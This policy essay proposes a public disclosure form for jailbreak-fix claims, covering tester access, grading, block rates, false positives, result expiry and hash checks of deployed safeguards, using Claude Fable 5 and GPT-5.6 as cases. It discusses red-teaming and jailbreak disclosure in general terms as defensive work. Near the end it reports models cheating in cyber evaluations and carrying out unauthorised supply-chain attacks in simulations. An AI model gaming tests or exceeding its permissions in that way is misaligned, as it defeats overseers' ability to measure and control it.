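The testers' field covers their hours, their access and what they stood to gain. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, testers earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. If the developer has switched off account bans, the testers' hours may understate the time a real attacker would need. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have lost an account, then adding the time a real attacker would need to get a new one. Suppose a tester succeeds after six hours and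 would have lost three accounts on the way, and a separate team finds that each new account takes four hours to get. The adjusted time is 18 hours (6 + 3 × 4). The form should give both figures, because the adjusted one depends on an estimate.

Two fields in the statement cover who chose the test requests and who graded the answers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers often grade jailbreaks themselves using unpublished criteria. They propose that developers publish criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Clymer and colleagues would grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives). A developer that uses such a scale should also state the minimum score it counts as a successful attack.

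The results field gives the block rate with its interval, and the false-positive field gives the share of harmless requests in a stated set that the same configuration blocks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its previous models. Without a false-positive rate, readers can't tell how much of the increase is attacks and how much is ordinary security work.

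The developer uses the unresolved findings field to list attacks that still work and tests that nobody could finish, such as UK AISI's check of the final GPT-5.5 safeguards. It uses the publication field to state who could edit, delay or stop the statement. In slides about CAISI's partnerships, NIST (2026) lists "confidential sharing of evaluation results" among the things its agreements with developers provide. Confidentiality can be reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed, but a favourable result is less convincing if the institute could not have published an unfavourable one.

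The last field says when the result expires.

### When a result expires

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute named several developments that could justify testing a model again, including new ways for users to fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), new software for running AI agents, and new methods of getting past safeguards. The table applies the same idea to a tested fix. The retests it lists are suggested minimums, and a developer worried about biological weapons would reasonably do more.

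| Change | Why the old result may not apply | Suggested minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may respond differently to the same attack | Replay known attacks, then search for new ones |
| Retrained classifier | Its scores can change on any request | Replay known attacks, check false positives, then search for new attacks |
| Higher threshold | Requests with borderline scores now get through | Recalculate from saved scores, then try borderline attacks |
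| New product surface | Requests may reach the model without passing the classifier | Replay known attacks through the whole product |
| New public attack | Anyone can now copy it | Try the attack and variations on it immediately |
| New tools or fine-tuning | Users may get the model to do things it couldn't do before | Repeat the tests with the new feature on |

A change of threshold is the easiest change to check. Suppose that, of 1,000 test attempts, ten scored below the threshold of 0.5 and got through, and another 25 scored between 0.5 and 0.6. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.6, all 35 will get through, and the block rate will fall from 99% to 96.5%. The developer can work this out from its records without rerunning the test. Lowering the threshold can't let through any attempt the old setting blocked, so the developer mainly needs to recheck false positives.

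Under these rules, Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology classifier would probably have required only a short replay of the cyber attacks. After the release of Fable 5.1 in September, the June result would no longer have applied to anyone using the new model.

The statement should also give the result an end date, because attackers keep working even when the developer changes nothing. The developer in the safety case forecasts its risk only one month ahead and allows itself a month to respond. Clymer and colleagues call that period arbitrary, but they tested it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk took about three months to cross the limit because novices would need a long time to finish a harmful project, so responding within a month was fast enough. A month would be too long for an attack that could do serious damage within days.

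### Is the deployed system the tested one?

A developer can show that two copies of a system match by using a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code. The check has three steps:

1. The developer bundles everything that decides what to block, including the classifier, the thresholds, the written policies and the rules for routing requests.
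2. The institute calculates the hash of the bundle on the system it is testing and puts it in the public statement.
3. After the release, the institute calculates the hash again on the system that serves the public. If the two codes match, so do the bundles.

Publishing the hash would reveal almost nothing to attackers about the bundle's contents. But ordinary readers can't do the third step because they have no access to the developer's servers, so they have to rely on the institute or the developer. The bundle could also leave something out. If a product sends some messages to the model without passing them through the classifier, checking that the two classifiers are identical won't reveal it.

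The institute should therefore compare what the two systems block as well. If they agree on 300 randomly chosen requests, then by the rule of three they probably disagree on no more than about 1% of similar requests. They could still differ on a rare type of request, so the sample should include replays of the attack that the fix was meant to block.

The tested system and the real one don't always have to be identical. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test version, it also retrains them whenever a tester gets three harmful requests answered. This makes the test version stronger, which would normally exaggerate how safe the real one is. Clymer and colleagues justify the difference with an expert judgement that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. A public statement can report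 a difference like this as long as it also gives the reason, so that readers who doubt the judgement can discount the result.

### The form for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The table shows the form filled in with public facts. For Fable 5, the claim is Anthropic's block rate for the Amazon technique and its account of CAISI's test. For GPT-5.6, the claim is OpenAI's response to the jailbreaks that UK AISI found.

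| Field | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and who makes it | Anthropic: the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in "over 99% of cases", and CAISI's researchers agree that the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | OpenAI: it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported |
| Configuration and surfaces | Fable 5 with the retrained classifier; version and surfaces tested not disclosed | Several successive versions; which models and surfaces UK AISI tested not disclosed |
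| Harms in scope | Finding and exploiting software flaws; full scope of CAISI's test not disclosed | Cybersecurity; whether UK AISI also tested biology not disclosed |
| Attacks tried | Known: the Amazon technique, number of attempts not disclosed. Variations: not disclosed. New: not disclosed | Known: replay results not disclosed. Variations: not disclosed. New: universal jailbreaks in every round, number not disclosed |
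| Testers' hours and access | Not disclosed for CAISI | Often hours per jailbreak, total not disclosed; grey-box access |
| Who chose the requests | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Grading | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Results with intervals | Over 99%; interval not disclosed | UK AISI succeeded in every round; success rates and intervals not disclosed |
| False positives | More in routine coding and debugging; rate not disclosed | OpenAI accepts that harmless users may face friction; rate not disclosed |
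| Unresolved findings | A very small fraction of cases may still produce information, which Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker; any CAISI findings not disclosed | UK AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks |
| Who controlled publication | Anthropic published the claim; CAISI's say over the wording not disclosed | OpenAI published the claim; UK AISI's say over the wording not disclosed |
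| Expiry | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, though OpenAI plans more tests with UK AISI |

"Not disclosed" doesn't mean that nobody did the work, and Anthropic and CAISI could probably fill most of the gaps in an afternoon.

OpenAI's statement has nearly as many gaps, but it is more useful because it includes the outside testers' unfavorable findings. Fable 5's statement has no comparable result from after the fix, so readers can't tell which model had the stronger safeguards.

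OpenAI's own automated attack would need a second form. The results field on that form would be better than either one in the table, because OpenAI names the benchmark and gives the attack's success rate before and after the mitigations. But OpenAI does not give the number of attempts, so the form would still have no confidence interval.

### A statement for Fable 5

The following statement stays within the public evidence:

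> Amazon researchers reported a technique that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one of them. In response, Anthropic retrained a safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It has not published the number of cases, how it defined a case, or who measured the rate. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, a US government testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its methods or results. Outsiders do not know whether its researchers looked for new ways past the retrained classifier, or whether they tested the version that users received on 1 July 2026. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often, but Anthropic has not said how much more. Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks. These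 results do not certify the model or apply to later versions.

Unlike some news reports, the statement leaves out the word "approved", attributes the account of CAISI's praise to Anthropic, and mentions the old safeguards.

Publishing the missing details would make the statement shorter and more impressive. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic had tried 1,000 different wordings of the technique and three had got through, it could have written that the classifier blocked 997 of 1,000 attempts, with a 95% interval of 99.1% to 99.9%. A real result like this would have supported the "over 99%" claim and replaced the list of things Anthropic hasn't published.

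### Does disclosure help attackers?

Some details would help attackers. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, reported early on that the UK institute would withhold detailed results and methods to stop people using them to manipulate its tests. But the form doesn't ask for prompts, harmful answers or classifier scores. Knowing that testers made 1,000 attempts in 40 hours isn't enough to build a jailbreak.

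Unresolved findings are more sensitive. If a developer announces that experts bypassed its biology safeguards in six hours and that it has no fix yet, attackers learn that looking for a bypass is worth their time. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing different amounts of detail with different groups. The public would get the form immediately. Governments and other affected developers would also get a description of the technique, but only the testers and the developer would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers.

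Delaying publication also helps. Software researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company repaired it, then published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar limits on disclosing jailbreaks. Researchers would keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but they could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. An independent clearinghouse could manage the process and publish how long each developer takes to fix reported problems. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

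Disclosure rules vary widely, even within one company. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme for biological and other weapons can't discuss even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement. Participants can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies immediately.

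The secrecy should end on a fixed date, even if the developer hasn't finished the fix. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, a promise to publish "after the fix" could delay publication indefinitely.

The objection still holds for a jailbreak that has no working fix and could cause great harm with a single answer. Even after the date has passed, the developer should probably publish only that such a jailbreak exists and how severe it is, and give the remaining details to governments.

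### Would critical reports cost institutes their access?

They might, since access is voluntary, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has still publicly criticised its partners' models several times in 2026. In July, it reported cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber abilities. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, it examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the same type of attack.

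These reports show that an institute can publish criticism, but they don't show that it can do so without consequences. They were also mostly about how models behave, and a developer may be more sensitive about a finding that its newly announced fix doesn't work.

It would help if the institute and the developer agreed on the form of the statement before the test and committed to publishing it whatever the result. The institute then wouldn't have to decide, with a bad result in hand, whether to risk the relationship by publishing. It could also list the developers that had accepted these terms, which would give developers a reason not to refuse them. This objection remains the hardest to answer, because a developer that expects to do badly can still refuse the test. Only a legal right of access, like the one the EU's AI Office has, would remove the problem.

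### Can urgent fixes wait for a form?

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, which is sensible when attackers may already be using the technique. Fable 5 was different because the model was offline while Anthropic retrained the classifier. Nobody could exploit the weakness in the meantime, and the pressure to move quickly came from customers and the government.

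In either case, the developer can release the fix first and publish the form in stages. On the first day, it can fill in the claim, the configuration and the replay results, and write "not yet done" in the section on new attacks. It could complete the form within a month, the period Clymer and colleagues allow for correcting a dangerous weakness. If a later search finds a way past the fix, the developer updates the form.

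Staged publication doesn't help an official who has to decide within days whether a model can return to the market. The official may have only the first version of the form, which doesn't include a search for new attacks. The decision may still be right, but the official should say publicly that it came before that search.
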